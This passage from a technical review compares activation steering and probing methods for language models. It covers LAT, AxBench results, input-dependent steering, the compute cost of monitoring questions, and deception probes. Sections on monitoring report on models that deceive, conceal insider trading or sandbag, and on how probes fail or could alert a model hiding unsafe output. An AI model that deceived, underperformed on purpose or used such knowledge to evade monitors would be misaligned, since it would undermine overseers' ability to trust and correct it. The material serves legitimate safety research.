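|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
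| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

To detect a concept by prompting, Wu and colleagues asked a language model to rate how strongly the concept was present. To steer by prompting, they had a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then placed it before the user's request. Their own method, ReFT-r1, trains a single vector for both detection and steering.

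Results for the linear probe confirm the result of the utility experiment on a much larger scale. The probe detected concepts as well as any other method, but steered worse than LAT or plain PCA. With sparse autoencoders, ignoring the labels and choosing the feature that best detected the concept in the training texts raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

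LAT did poorly on both tests, but Wu and colleagues, unlike the 2023 method, did not ask the model about the concept. They took the activations of all the tokens in the training texts, paired them at random, scaled each difference to length 1 and ran PCA. Two random tokens differ in grammar, position and subject, and these differences can obscure the concept. The separate PCA row uses only the positive texts, so centring removes whatever the concept adds to all of them. Including the negative texts made no significant difference. AxBench is therefore a fair test of PCA on ordinary text. Its results fit Zou and colleagues' finding that accuracy drops sharply without the template, but they don't show how well LAT would have done with one.

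A better vector probably would not have caught up with prompting, though. The difference of means, which used the same tokens and no question, had the best detection score, but its steering score was only about a quarter of prompting's. The gap also grew with model size. Prompting improved from about 0.7 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the difference of means stayed between 0.16 and 0.32 at every layer tested. Raising the steering strength didn't help, because it made every method worse at following the instruction. In the earlier layers, the concept also became less evident once the strength passed a certain point.

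It is less clear how far these results apply to a concept like honesty. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels on the public list tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. A classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.914, far above LAT's. Prompting should also excel at getting a certain word or topic, since chat models learn to follow such requests. The contrast vector, which AxBench did not include, worked on TruthfulQA even though instructions to be truthful failed there.

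Detection also became harder when the concept was rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts per concept, so only about 1% of the texts were positive. They measured F1, which is high only when a detector finds most of the positive texts and raises few false alarms. The scores for LAT and PCA fell substantially. Anyone monitoring for a rare behaviour such as deception would face a similar imbalance.

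### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can fail on many inputs even when it works on average. If a vector raises some measure of the desired behaviour by 2 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average still rises by 0.8. Tan and colleagues therefore looked at individual inputs. They used 40 sets of questions, most of them about a model's personality or behaviour. Each question had two answers, marked A and B. They computed their vectors as differences of means.

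For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer showing the behaviour minus its raw score for the other answer. They measured this difference at seven vector strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works and negative if adding it makes the behaviour less likely. For example, if the difference rises steadily from −3 to 3 over this range, the steerability is 2.

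In every set of questions, steerability varied widely between inputs and was negative for some, meaning the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. In several sets, this happened for almost half of the inputs. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the desired answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No" where those were the options. Even so, the corrigibility vector worked better when the desired answer was B, and the self-awareness vector worked better when it was A. Correcting for a model's ordinary preference for one letter wouldn't remove this difference, because the difference is in how far the vector moves the answer from its starting point. In many sets of questions, most of the variation remained unexplained.

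The vectors transferred fairly well to new prompts. The team extracted them with ordinary prompts, then tested them on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer without these instructions were mostly easy to steer with them, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although the effects were weaker on average. The same behaviours also tended to be easy to steer in both models, so success may depend more on the behaviour, and on the questions used to represent it, than on the model.

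Tan and colleagues also found that vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is inconvenient, because people mostly want to use steering to make a model do things it would not otherwise do.

These experiments didn't use PCA, but there is little reason to expect LAT to be more reliable, because PCA, unlike a difference of means, doesn't average out the letters when the data is balanced. Zou and colleagues reported only average results for steering on TruthfulQA, so we can't tell from their figures how many questions steering moved the wrong way.

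### Adjusting the strength to the input

If inputs respond so differently, a single strength for all of them will be too weak for some and too strong for others. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the direction fixed and let the strength depend on the activation. Their method, CLAS, replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + (*a* · *h* + *b*) *v*

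Each layer has its own vector *a* and number *b*, which together determine the steering strength. Suppose *a* = (0.5, 0) and *b* = −1. The activation (4, 1) then gets a strength of 1, (2, 3) gets 0 and does not change, and (0, 1) gets −1, so it moves in the opposite direction. If *a* is zero, this is ordinary steering with a fixed strength *b* at that layer.

Hsu and colleagues learn *a* and *b* from ten prompts with model answers, making those answers more probable while keeping the language model's weights fixed. They tested the method on 11 tasks, including solving maths problems step by step, translating and refusing unsafe requests. The prompts did not mention the desired behaviour. The table shows average accuracy in per cent using vectors from the Recursive Feature Machine, the supervised algorithm that Hazenoot and colleagues used for financial texts.

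| Model | Fixed strength | CLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3 | 58.9 |

With the difference of means as the direction, CLAS also did better in all four models, by between 1.6 and 13.2 points. The benefit depended on the task. For maths problems, accuracy rose from 42% to 76%, averaged over the models. For making a text more positive, it rose only from 86% to 87.5%, and for making the style more pompous, it fell from about 82% to 77%. A fixed strength seems to be enough to change the tone of a whole text. CLAS can also push different parts of one reply in opposite directions, for example by making one field of a structured reply positive and the next negative.

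As a control, Hsu and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random directions. With a fixed strength, these rarely worked, and average accuracy was between 23% and 36%. With CLAS, it rose to between 47% and 72%. In Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction with a learned strength scored 72.4%, higher than the 65.1% for a real concept vector with a fixed strength. Much of what CLAS learns must therefore be in *a* and *b*, which training can adapt to almost any direction. So successful steering is good evidence of what a vector means only when the strength is fixed, or when random vectors given the same treatment fail.

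The team ran the same check on detection. They scored texts along each direction and trained a simple classifier on the labeled scores. Averaged over the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the concept vectors classified 95% of the texts correctly, compared with 67% for random directions. At the best layer for each task, however, random directions reached 90%, so high accuracy at one carefully chosen layer can be less impressive than it looks.

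Steering a model towards one task can also make it worse at others. Hsu and colleagues steered a model towards one of three tasks and tested it on all 11 tasks. Its score on a broad test of following instructions barely fell, but its scores on some narrow tests fell much further. A researcher who checks only general ability could miss this damage.

### A defence of sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute AxBench's low score for sparse autoencoders, arguing that many of the features had poor labels. If a feature labelled "baseball" actually represents scoreboards, steering with it will seem to fail even though the feature works.

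They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For each tag, they looked for features that were active in posts with the tag and inactive in the others, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. In Gemma-2-9B, features from several of the sites scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA and far above the original score for sparse autoencoders, but still below prompting.

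Part of the improvement probably came from an easier test. The selection favoured common topics with a well-matched feature, while AxBench had drawn its concepts from the whole list. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which Jørgensen and Hansen suggest is because the model could understand them more easily. But the better labels did more than make the test easier, since they nearly closed the wide gap between features and prompting in how well each brought the concept into the text. Jørgensen and Hansen also found replies that matched the label but still got a grade of 0 from AxBench's judge.

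A sparse autoencoder has separate weights for detecting a feature and for writing it back into the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen steer with the writing weights because weights trained for detection may also reflect things other than the concept. The same problem makes logistic regression a poor source of steering vectors. LAT, by contrast, uses one vector for both detection and steering.

Their defence doesn't apply to LAT's score on AxBench either, because Wu and colleagues computed each LAT vector from texts written for its concept, so it couldn't have been given another feature's label. The missing question is a better explanation for LAT's score. Even for sparse autoencoders, Jørgensen and Hansen recommend steering mainly as a research tool for checking what a feature represents. They describe it as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a finished product.

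## Why asking a question takes a separate model call, and what it costs

A company that runs a model may want to monitor it for deception, power-seeking and other concepts throughout every conversation. To look for a concept in a new text with LAT, a researcher has to put the text into a question that names the concept and run the model on the result. This takes a separate model call because the model would not have processed that question in its ordinary work. For this reason, Abdelwahab and colleagues conclude that LAT is "unsuitable for continuous monitoring", and they train probes on ordinary text instead.

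The objection is valid for concept templates but doesn't apply to function templates. Using concept templates to check a 500-token reply for ten concepts can add anywhere from 150 tokens to almost nine million, depending on where the questions go, how often someone asks them and how much stored computation the software can reuse.

### The activation that ordinary output lacks

LAT extracts a truthfulness vector from activations at the word "is" in "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". By then the model has processed the answer and is about to rate it. Suppose the model tells a user that the height of Mount Everest is 29,029 feet. The model already computes activations for every token of this reply, but none of those tokens comes at the end of a question about truthfulness. Getting an activation there requires adding the question and running the model on it. Reading at the word "truthfulness"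 would require the same extra run, because that word is also part of the question.

A researcher could still take the dot product of the vector with the activation at "feet", but there is little reason to trust the result. At that word the model is predicting how the text continues, not rating an answer. LAT's accuracy also dropped sharply when Zou and colleagues removed the template.

Function templates avoid the problem because their vectors come from the tokens of a reply. Any later reply has the same kind of tokens, so the software can score each token as the model writes it. Abdelwahab and colleagues describe LAT only in its concept form, so their objection doesn't apply to the honesty detector.

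### Before the text or after it

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI (2025) work out how much compute such questions take. They compare two templates. The first names the concept before the text and asks about it afterwards, as LAT does. For violence, it asks the model to evaluate whether the following passage contains violence, gives the passage, and then asks "Does the passage contain violence?" The second template puts the passage first and everything about violence after it.

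Let *C* stand for the computation needed to process a text, and *N* for the number of concepts. With a prefix and a suffix, the total is roughly

*C*(conversation) + *N* × *C*(prefix + conversation + suffix)

The first term is the model's ordinary work, including writing the reply. With only a suffix, the total is roughly

*C*(conversation) + *C*(transcript) + *N* × *C*(suffix)

The second template takes less compute because the software can reuse the passage's key-value cache for every question. With a prefix, it can't reuse the cache because the passage follows different words for each concept, so the model has to process the whole passage again.

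The middle term, *C*(transcript), is there because Tillman and Mossing convert the conversation to plain text with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:" and place it inside a single message before asking about it. The model then reads the conversation as a document to assess instead of taking part in it. But the converted text doesn't match the original, so the software can't reuse the original conversation's cache. Adding the question to the end of the original conversation would remove this term and leave only the suffixes.

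### A worked example

Suppose the context is 1,500 tokens long and the model writes a 500-token reply. An operator wants to check for ten concepts, using a 20-token prefix and a 15-token suffix. For simplicity, we ignore the few tokens that the chat format and transcript labels add.

With both the prefix and the suffix, one check at the end of the reply takes 10 × (20 + 2,000 + 15) = 20,350 extra tokens, about ten times the 2,000 tokens of the conversation. With the suffix alone, it takes 2,000 + 10 × 15 = 2,150. If the suffixes extend the live cache, which the model built up during the conversation, it takes 10 × 15 = 150.

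The suffix-only template saves this much only because there are ten concepts. With one concept, it uses 2,015 tokens instead of 2,035. Either way, the check roughly doubles the number of tokens the model processes, which is still a smaller increase than steering with the contrast vector causes.

If the operator checks after every token of the reply, the text grows from 1,501 to 2,000 tokens over the 500 checks, averaging 1,750.5. The template adds 35 tokens. Software that reruns everything each time therefore processes 500 × 10 × 1,785.5 = 8,927,500 tokens in total.

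Caching removes almost all of this. The software can keep a separate copy of the conversation for each concept, with that concept's prefix at the start, and add each new token of the reply to all ten copies. Each copy then processes 2,020 tokens once, plus 15 for the suffix at each of the 500 checks, for a total of 95,200 tokens across all ten copies.

| Method | One check at the end | A check after every reply token |
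|---|---|---|
| Prefix and suffix, rerun each time | 20,350 | 8,927,500 |
| Prefix and suffix, one cached copy per concept | 20,350 | 95,200 |
| Suffix only, one cached transcript | 2,150 | 77,000 |
| Suffix only, on the live cache | 150 | 75,000 |
| Dot product with existing activations | 0 | 0 |

The position of the question matters a great deal for a single check, but much less than caching does for constant checking, because 75,000 of the tokens in each cached version are suffixes that the model has to process whatever came before them.

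The table also shows that the seriousness of the objection depends on how often the operator checks. One check per reply on the live cache adds 7.5% to the tokens the model processes, which many operators could accept. A check after every token adds 150 tokens for each one the model writes, bringing the total to 38.5 times the length of the conversation, even with the question that uses the fewest tokens. Checking after every 50 tokens would add only 1,500 tokens in all, but could miss a brief rise in a concept between checks.

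### Tokens, time and memory

A token count is only a rough guide to delay. A model writes its reply one token at a time, but it can process all the tokens of a question in parallel. Ten questions about the same text can also be processed at the same time. So 150 tokens of questions take much less time than 150 tokens of reply.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, measured the effect of the cache on a similar check. Their method looks for harmful requests by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to two kinds of opening for its reply, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help" and "Sorry, I cannot". It uses probabilities instead of activations, but it also adds short pieces of text to a prompt that the model has already processed. The cache cut the added delay from 30.3 to 3.3 milliseconds with Llama-3.1-8B, and from 246 to 15 milliseconds with the 70B version. Across eight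 models, the cached check was between 5 and 16 times faster. The saving should grow with the length of the prompt, since a longer prompt mainly slows the uncached check.

Caches take up memory, though. In Llama-3.1-8B at the usual 16-bit precision, the keys and values for one token occupy about 0.13 megabytes. Caching ten copies of the example conversation, one for each concept's prefix, would take more than 2.6 gigabytes for a single user. Each suffix added to the live cache takes only a few megabytes, which the software can free after the check.

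Reading activations that the model has already computed takes far less computation than any of this. Scoring one activation of 4,096 numbers against a concept vector takes about 8,000 additions and multiplications. Running an 8-billion-parameter model on one token takes about 16 billion, or two million times as many. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) similarly found that probes on ordinary activations used about a millionth as much computation as language models that performed about equally well at the same monitoring task.

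### A question on the live cache

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, show that the kind of question that takes the least compute can work. After the user's message, the software adds a 29-token instruction to a branch of the live cache and reads the activation at its last token. It then discards the branch, so the check doesn't change the model's reply. This is more accurately described as a very short separate call, because the 29 tokens still have to go through the model's layers and only the check needs them. David and Fomin, however, describe it as adding no separate forward pass.

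They trained probes to tell malicious requests from benign ones in three open-weight models, using 13 sets of prompts. They trained each probe on all the sets but one and tested it on the remaining set, to measure how well it works on unfamiliar attacks. They also varied the instruction to find out which part of it helps. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with a probe used on the request alone.

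| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| "Read the message carefully" | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| "Classify it as A or B" | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| "Classify it as malicious or benign" | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The wording in the table is a paraphrase. Asking the model to classify the request improved detection in Llama and Gemma, but specifying the classes in the instruction made little difference. In Qwen, the plain probe was already so accurate that there was little room for improvement. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy had similarly found that, in older models, questions on the right topic did not consistently outperform questions on the wrong one.

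This suggests a way to use even fewer tokens. If an instruction to choose between A and B works for any concept, ten trained probes could all use the same activation, and the suffixes in the example would add 15 tokens per check instead of 150. This is speculative because David and Fomin tested only one distinction. Naming the classes also helped when they allowed false alarms on just 1% of harmless requests, which is the sort of limit a real monitor would need. LAT could not use such a generic instruction, because it relies mainly on the question to tie the vector to a particular concept, whereas a probe learns the concept from its labels.

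An unsuitable suffix can also make the results worse. Asking Llama to read the message carefully helped on some sets of prompts but lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.63 on another. David and Fomin checked only the user's request, before the reply began, so their results don't show how well a question would work on the reply. To check the reply, an operator would have to interrupt it or wait for it to end.

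LAT's standard template can't use the live cache because it names the concept before the text. A shorter template with only the closing phrase, "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", could use it. But a vector extracted with the full template might not fit the activations from the shorter one, so a researcher would have to extract the vector again with the shorter template.

### Does the question improve detection?

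Tillman and Mossing tested whether the extra computation is worthwhile, using the activations of an earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They chose four tasks:

- detecting harassment, in 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand;
- detecting violence, in the same passages;
- detecting wrong answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that its makers chose because GPT-4o finds them hard;
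- telling positive from negative film reviews, in about 10,000 reviews from Rotten Tomatoes.

For SimpleQA, they had the model answer each question five times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. This excludes lucky guesses and occasional slips. They set aside a fifth of each task's data for testing and made sure no SimpleQA question appeared in both parts.

They then compared several detectors. The unprompted probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the text. Prompted probing adds a question about the concept and trains the same kind of probe on the activation at the end of the question, so it resembles LAT with labels in place of PCA. A third method records the highest value each sparse autoencoder feature reaches anywhere in the text, then trains a probe on the 1,000 features that differ most between the two classes. This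 method needs no question, but it requires a trained autoencoder.

The fourth method uses the model's output scores rather than its activations. It prompts the model with a question about whether the text contains the concept, then subtracts the raw score for "No" from the raw score for "Yes". The difference can be used to rank texts from least to most likely to contain the concept.

The prompted probe did better than the unprompted one, especially when there were few labelled examples. With plenty of examples, the sparse autoencoder probe did as well as the prompted one. With enough data, all three kinds of probe could beat the model's own answer. Their lead over it was especially large for wrong answers to SimpleQA, where the activations evidently contained information about errors that was missing from the model's yes-or-no answer.

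Tillman and Mossing also tested the probes on unfamiliar kinds of text. They trained probes to detect harassment or violence in English and tested them in other languages, then ran a similar test between single messages and longer conversations. For a given accuracy on familiar text, the prompted probe did at least as well as the unprompted one on unfamiliar text in all four comparisons. The autoencoder probe did worse than the unprompted one in two of them. The question seems to help a probe learn something more general than the features of its training texts, which fits David and Fomin's results on unfamiliar attacks.

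Putting the question only after the text worked almost as well as putting it both before and after. In the example above, an operator could cut a single check from 20,350 tokens to 2,150 with a small loss of accuracy. Tillman and Mossing used the suffix alone in their main experiments for this reason.

### LAT against the model's own answer

LAT did less well. Tillman and Mossing gave it the template that needs more compute, with both a prefix and a suffix. They took the differences between the last-token activations of all pairs of training texts, ran PCA on them and chose the sign that worked better on the training data. With few examples, LAT did about as well as the prompted probe. More examples didn't raise its accuracy much, and it levelled off below that of the model's own yes-or-no answer.

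Tillman and Mossing tried pairing only texts with different labels, in case PCA had picked up some unrelated difference between the texts. This pairing should make the concept a larger part of the variation, but it helped little or not at all. The direction may have been roughly right already, and LAT may have lost accuracy because PCA, unlike a trained probe, doesn't adjust the direction to separate the two groups.

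This result conflicts with Zou and colleagues' finding that LAT outperformed direct ratings on TruthfulQA. Tillman and Mossing suggest that GPT-4o answers the question better because it is more capable than Llama 2. This is plausible, since LAT's lead over ratings was by far the largest in the smallest Llama model, although it didn't shrink steadily as the models grew. Tillman and Mossing's task was also harder, because it involved ranking unrelated passages against one another, while on TruthfulQA LAT only had to compare answers to the same question.

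This comparison matters because getting the model's answer takes no extra computation. A single pass on "Does the passage contain violence?" produces both the activation at the last token and the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". LAT would save computation only if the model had to write a long answer, which a yes-or-no question doesn't require. Anyone who has run the model could just read its answer, so LAT has to give a better result to justify extracting a vector.

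Other evidence also suggests that a model's answer to a direct question is hard to outperform. Yang and colleagues asked eight models whether a request was harmful and got average F1 scores of 83 to 87 out of 100. A classifier trained on the models' activations, without a question, scored 73 to 76. They used this classifier as a baseline for their own method, so they may not have optimized it fully. McKenzie and colleagues looked for conversations with a risk of serious harm, such as requests for medical advice, and their largest prompted models generally ranked conversations better than their probes did.

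Tillman and Mossing probably also underestimated how accurately the model can answer. They spent little effort on wording the question and did not let the model reason before answering, which could help with subtle cases. Adding solved examples to the prompt did not help, however, and tended to make the answers worse for harassment and violence. They also did not test a model fine-tuned for moderation, though they mention informally that a much smaller one, trained on more data, matched or slightly beat their best methods.

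Abdelwahab and colleagues also object to asking because a prompted classifier that reads a model's output can infer what the model was "thinking" only from its words, which doesn't help if the output is deceptive. This is a fair objection to using a second model as the judge, but it also applies to LAT's concept template, where the model judges a finished text too. Asking the question on the live cache comes closer to what the researchers want, because it uses the keys and values that the model computed as it wrote, but the activation at the end of the question still reflects a judgement made afterwards.

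### When the extra call is worth it

LAT's main advantage over a probe is that it needs only a handful of labels, to choose the direction's sign and the layer. Asking the model a question requires no labels, so this is no reason to prefer LAT to asking.

Labels have also become easier to get, because another language model can supply them. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on conversations that GPT-4o had written and labelled, and the probes worked on real medical notes and chat logs. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probes would be used improved them noticeably. The argument for LAT is therefore strongest when nobody can produce reliable labels, such as labels for whether a model believes what it is writing. But without reliable labels, it is also hard to test whether the vector is right.

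LAT may work better than asking when something distorts the model's answer, as the misleading hints did on the Utility task. An operator who expects users to influence the model might make the separate call and read the activation at the concept's name instead of trusting the reply. The results on TruthfulQA were mixed, though, so the operator would have to test this first.

The extra model call is easier to justify for someone with a moderate number of labels. Prompted probing needs fewer labels than unprompted probing, works better on unfamiliar text and can outperform the model's own answer. Tillman and Mossing recommend it when there is computing power to spare. They also tried giving the probe the model's answer as an extra input, but this did only about as well as the better of the two alone, so there is little point in combining them.

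A question might also make the model compute something it had not computed while writing, which a probe on the original activations could not detect. Tillman and Mossing raise this possibility but doubt that it mattered in their tasks, because with enough data the autoencoder probe did about as well without a question.

They also worry that a monitoring question could alert a model that has learned to cover for its own unsafe output. A probe avoids this because it needs no extra model call.

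An operator can combine the two methods. McKenzie and colleagues score every conversation with a probe that needs little computation, send the uncertain ones to a language model, and average the two scores. For a given amount of computation, this generally worked better than either method alone. Combining them helped even when the language model was less accurate than the probe, which suggests that they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, asking all ten questions about only 5% of conversations would reduce the prefix-and-suffix template's average from 20,350 tokens per conversation to about 1,020.

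The best choice of conversations to send on depends on how common the concept is. McKenzie and colleagues choose those with scores closest to the median. This suits their test data, in which half of the conversations were high-stakes, so the median lies near the boundary between the two groups. If only one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, the median conversation would be an ordinary one, and the operator would do better to send on those near the threshold for an alarm. The probe also has to detect the rare cases. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on harmless conversations, their best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. At a rate of 20% to 40%, the probe detected far more, and that rate is acceptable for a first filter because a false alarm only leads to another model call.

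## Reading a concept while the model writes

A vector from a function template can score every token of a reply as the model writes it, without asking the model a question or making an extra model call. Later researchers mostly replaced PCA with trained probes, and Google now runs such probes on requests to its Gemini models.

### The honesty detector

Zou and colleagues tested their honesty vectors on statements they had not used to extract the vectors. More than 90% of the time, the scores correctly showed whether the model had been told to be honest or dishonest.

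To make a lie detector, they take the 20 middle layers, where the vectors worked best, and add up the negated honesty scores for each token *t*:

*d*(*t*) = −[*v*₁ · *h*₁(*t*) + *v*₂ · *h*₂(*t*) + … + *v*₂₀ · *h*₂₀(*t*)]

Here *v*₁ to *v*₂₀ are the vectors for the 20 layers, and *h*₁(*t*) to *h*₂₀(*t*) are the token's activations at those layers. A high value means the activations resemble those recorded under the dishonest instruction. Layers with longer activation vectors contribute more to the sum, unless the researcher rescales the activations first.

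Zou and colleagues tried the detector on conversations in which nobody told the model to lie but it had a reason to. In one, the model plays a student who got a D− on an exam and has secretly thrown away the teacher's gradebook. The teacher asks each student to report their own grade. The model's first reply is that it would admit to the D−. When the user asks what it would do if it had to avoid a bad grade, it replies that it would claim a B+. The detector's scores were higher in the second reply.

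The first reply also raised the detector's score in places, so the researchers looked at the probabilities the model had assigned to each grade. These were 39.8% for D, 37.3% for C, 11.6% for B and 11.3% for A. The three false grades, C, B and A, totaled about 60%, so picking a letter at random according to these probabilities would have produced a lie more often than the truth. People want such a detector for cases like this, where the text alone looks honest. However, anyone who knew which token to check could have found the same warning in the model's output probabilities.

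### Discussing a lie and telling one

In the same conversation, the detector responded to the words "say that I did better", although the model was explaining why it would *not* do that. It also responded when the model remarked that a B+ was not high enough to raise suspicion. Zou and colleagues conclude that the detector picks up lies and also thoughts about lying and its consequences. An operator who relied on it would get alarms when a model was refusing a request to deceive someone.

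They built similar detectors for immorality and power-seeking and tried them on Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open-weight chat model. Both responded when the model's output included the option of threatening children with a gun to get money. But the immorality detector also responded to the phrase "use the gun" in harmless text. The researchers suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral acts, and they warn that the detector may not track intent.

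These are single examples, and Zou and colleagues left a full evaluation to later work. Their figure of 90% only measures how well the vector detects an instruction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes of the same kind detected deceptive instructions even when the model's answer happened to be correct, and couldn't tell successful deception from failed deception. Such a probe might still help detect that someone has told a model to deceive, but it can't verify a particular statement.

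*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also reports that probes trained only on neutrally worded pairs learn shortcuts that fail after trivial changes to the text. Adding training examples in as few as four styles made the probes work on styles that were not in the training data. Zou and colleagues used plain statements of fact for their honesty vector, so that vector may have the same weakness.

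### Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, kept the paired instructions and the simple facts but trained a logistic regression on the activations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on two much harder tests, one in which models concealed insider trading and another in which they sandbagged, or deliberately did badly on a test of their abilities. But the probe also sometimes responded to honest replies, and later studies found that it often flagged fiction and role-play. It may partly be separating factual writing from invention.

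Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, and tested it on ten sets of the model's own replies. They also had another language model write new pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and white lies, and trained a probe on each pair. The table shows AUROC on some of the tests. Three of them come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict the answers they give when asked neutrally.

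| Test | Default instructions | Best of the 16 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game, where the prompt asks for lies | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK: disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK: doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK: known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The default probe did about as well as guessing on sandbagging, so the earlier score of 0.96 does not hold for every model and set-up. It did worse than guessing on known facts. This may be because, as Natarajan and colleagues suggest, the probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. In one example, Gemma plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. Gemma answers truthfully, and the probe flags the answer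 as deceptive.

The right-hand column is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best probe for each test after seeing the results. When they chose a single probe on separate examples and used it for all ten tests, it averaged only 0.721. They therefore built artificial tests for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe trained for a given kind beat the default probe in 12 of the 16 cases, but it was among the three best probes in only eight.

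Probes trained on part of a test set and evaluated on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contain nearly everything a detector needs to sort these replies. Finding the right direction is hard without labelled examples of that kind of deception.

To find out what makes a good probe, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of them with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the results, the layer for 2.7% and the facts for 2.5%. In the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. They conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than anything about the content. The figures don't establish this, because instructions would matter just as much if some instruction pairs introduced more unrelated differences than others, for example in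 tone. A LAT vector from a function template comes from the same kind of paired activations, so its quality probably also depends on the wording.

### Following a concept through a story

Abdelwahab and colleagues used matched texts instead of opposite instructions to train their probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. For each concept, they:

1. took passages of one to three sentences from books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library;
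2. had GPT-4o write two new texts with the structure of each passage, one that contained the concept and one that did not;
3. had GPT-4o label all the texts again, with a prompt they had refined until it matched human labels more than 90% of the time;
4. kept a pair only if the two labels differed.

Because the two texts in a pair have the same structure, the probe should not be able to guess the label from sentence length or grammar. The finished sets ranged from 8,296 texts for investigation to 15,350 for envy. The researchers trained a probe at every layer of seven open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3-8B, the probe for ambition at layer 15 was 91% accurate. When the researchers shuffled the labels or trained on random text, accuracy fell to about 50%.

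They also tested whether the probe was finding the concept in the activations or learning it from the thousands of examples. To limit what a probe could learn, they ran PCA on activations from the original book passages, kept the first 20, 40 or 80 components, and trained a probe on the scores along those components. The table shows the percentage accuracy for ambition at layer 15.

| Model | 20 components | 40 | 80 | Full activation |
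|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74 | 78 | 80 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77 | 80 | 83 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 76 | 78 | 82 | 89 |

Abdelwahab and colleagues emphasise that a probe with about 80 parameters still has good accuracy, which supports their claim that the concept is in the activations. But the smaller probe loses 7 to 11 points at this layer, and it takes no less computation to run because the software still needs the full activation to compute the 80 scores.

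The table also suggests why LAT needs its question. The first 20 components of ordinary text leave out much of what the full probe uses to recognise ambition, so the first component alone would probably represent something else. However, the book passages were not chosen to vary in ambition, and a better selection might place ambition in an earlier component.

To test whether a probe can follow a concept over time, the team had a language model write 50 stories for each concept. Each story has three paragraphs of ten sentences, joined by two linking sentences, and the concept appears only in the linking sentences. The team fed each story to the model and applied the probe to the activation at the end of every word.

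Averaged over the 50 stories, the ambition probe's output in Llama-3-8B rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below it afterwards. Probes for ambition and investigation could also run on the same text, each responding to a different part of a sentence. The researchers then tried averaging all activations up to the current word, which had worked better in short texts than using the last token at most layers. In the stories, the rise and fall disappeared with this method, because by the second linking sentence the average covers 22 sentences, only two of which contain the concept.

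We can't tell from a smooth average over 50 stories how often the probe would be wrong in any one of them. If it misclassified 9% of sentences, as it did with the short texts, it would raise an average of 2.7 false alarms per story and at most two correct ones. Abdelwahab and colleagues name further limits. One language model wrote all the texts from one prompt, so accuracy on the test set may overstate how well the probes do on other writing. The researchers checked only samples to see whether the paired texts had the same structure, and other patterns could still reveal the label. Students supplied the human labels, some of which were a matter of opinion. The team also doesn't know whether other concepts would behave like these four.

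Another limitation is that the probed models read these stories but didn't write them. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can follow a concept in a text, but not that it can reveal something the model is considering and hasn't written, which is the situation that matters most for monitoring.

### Long replies and changing roles

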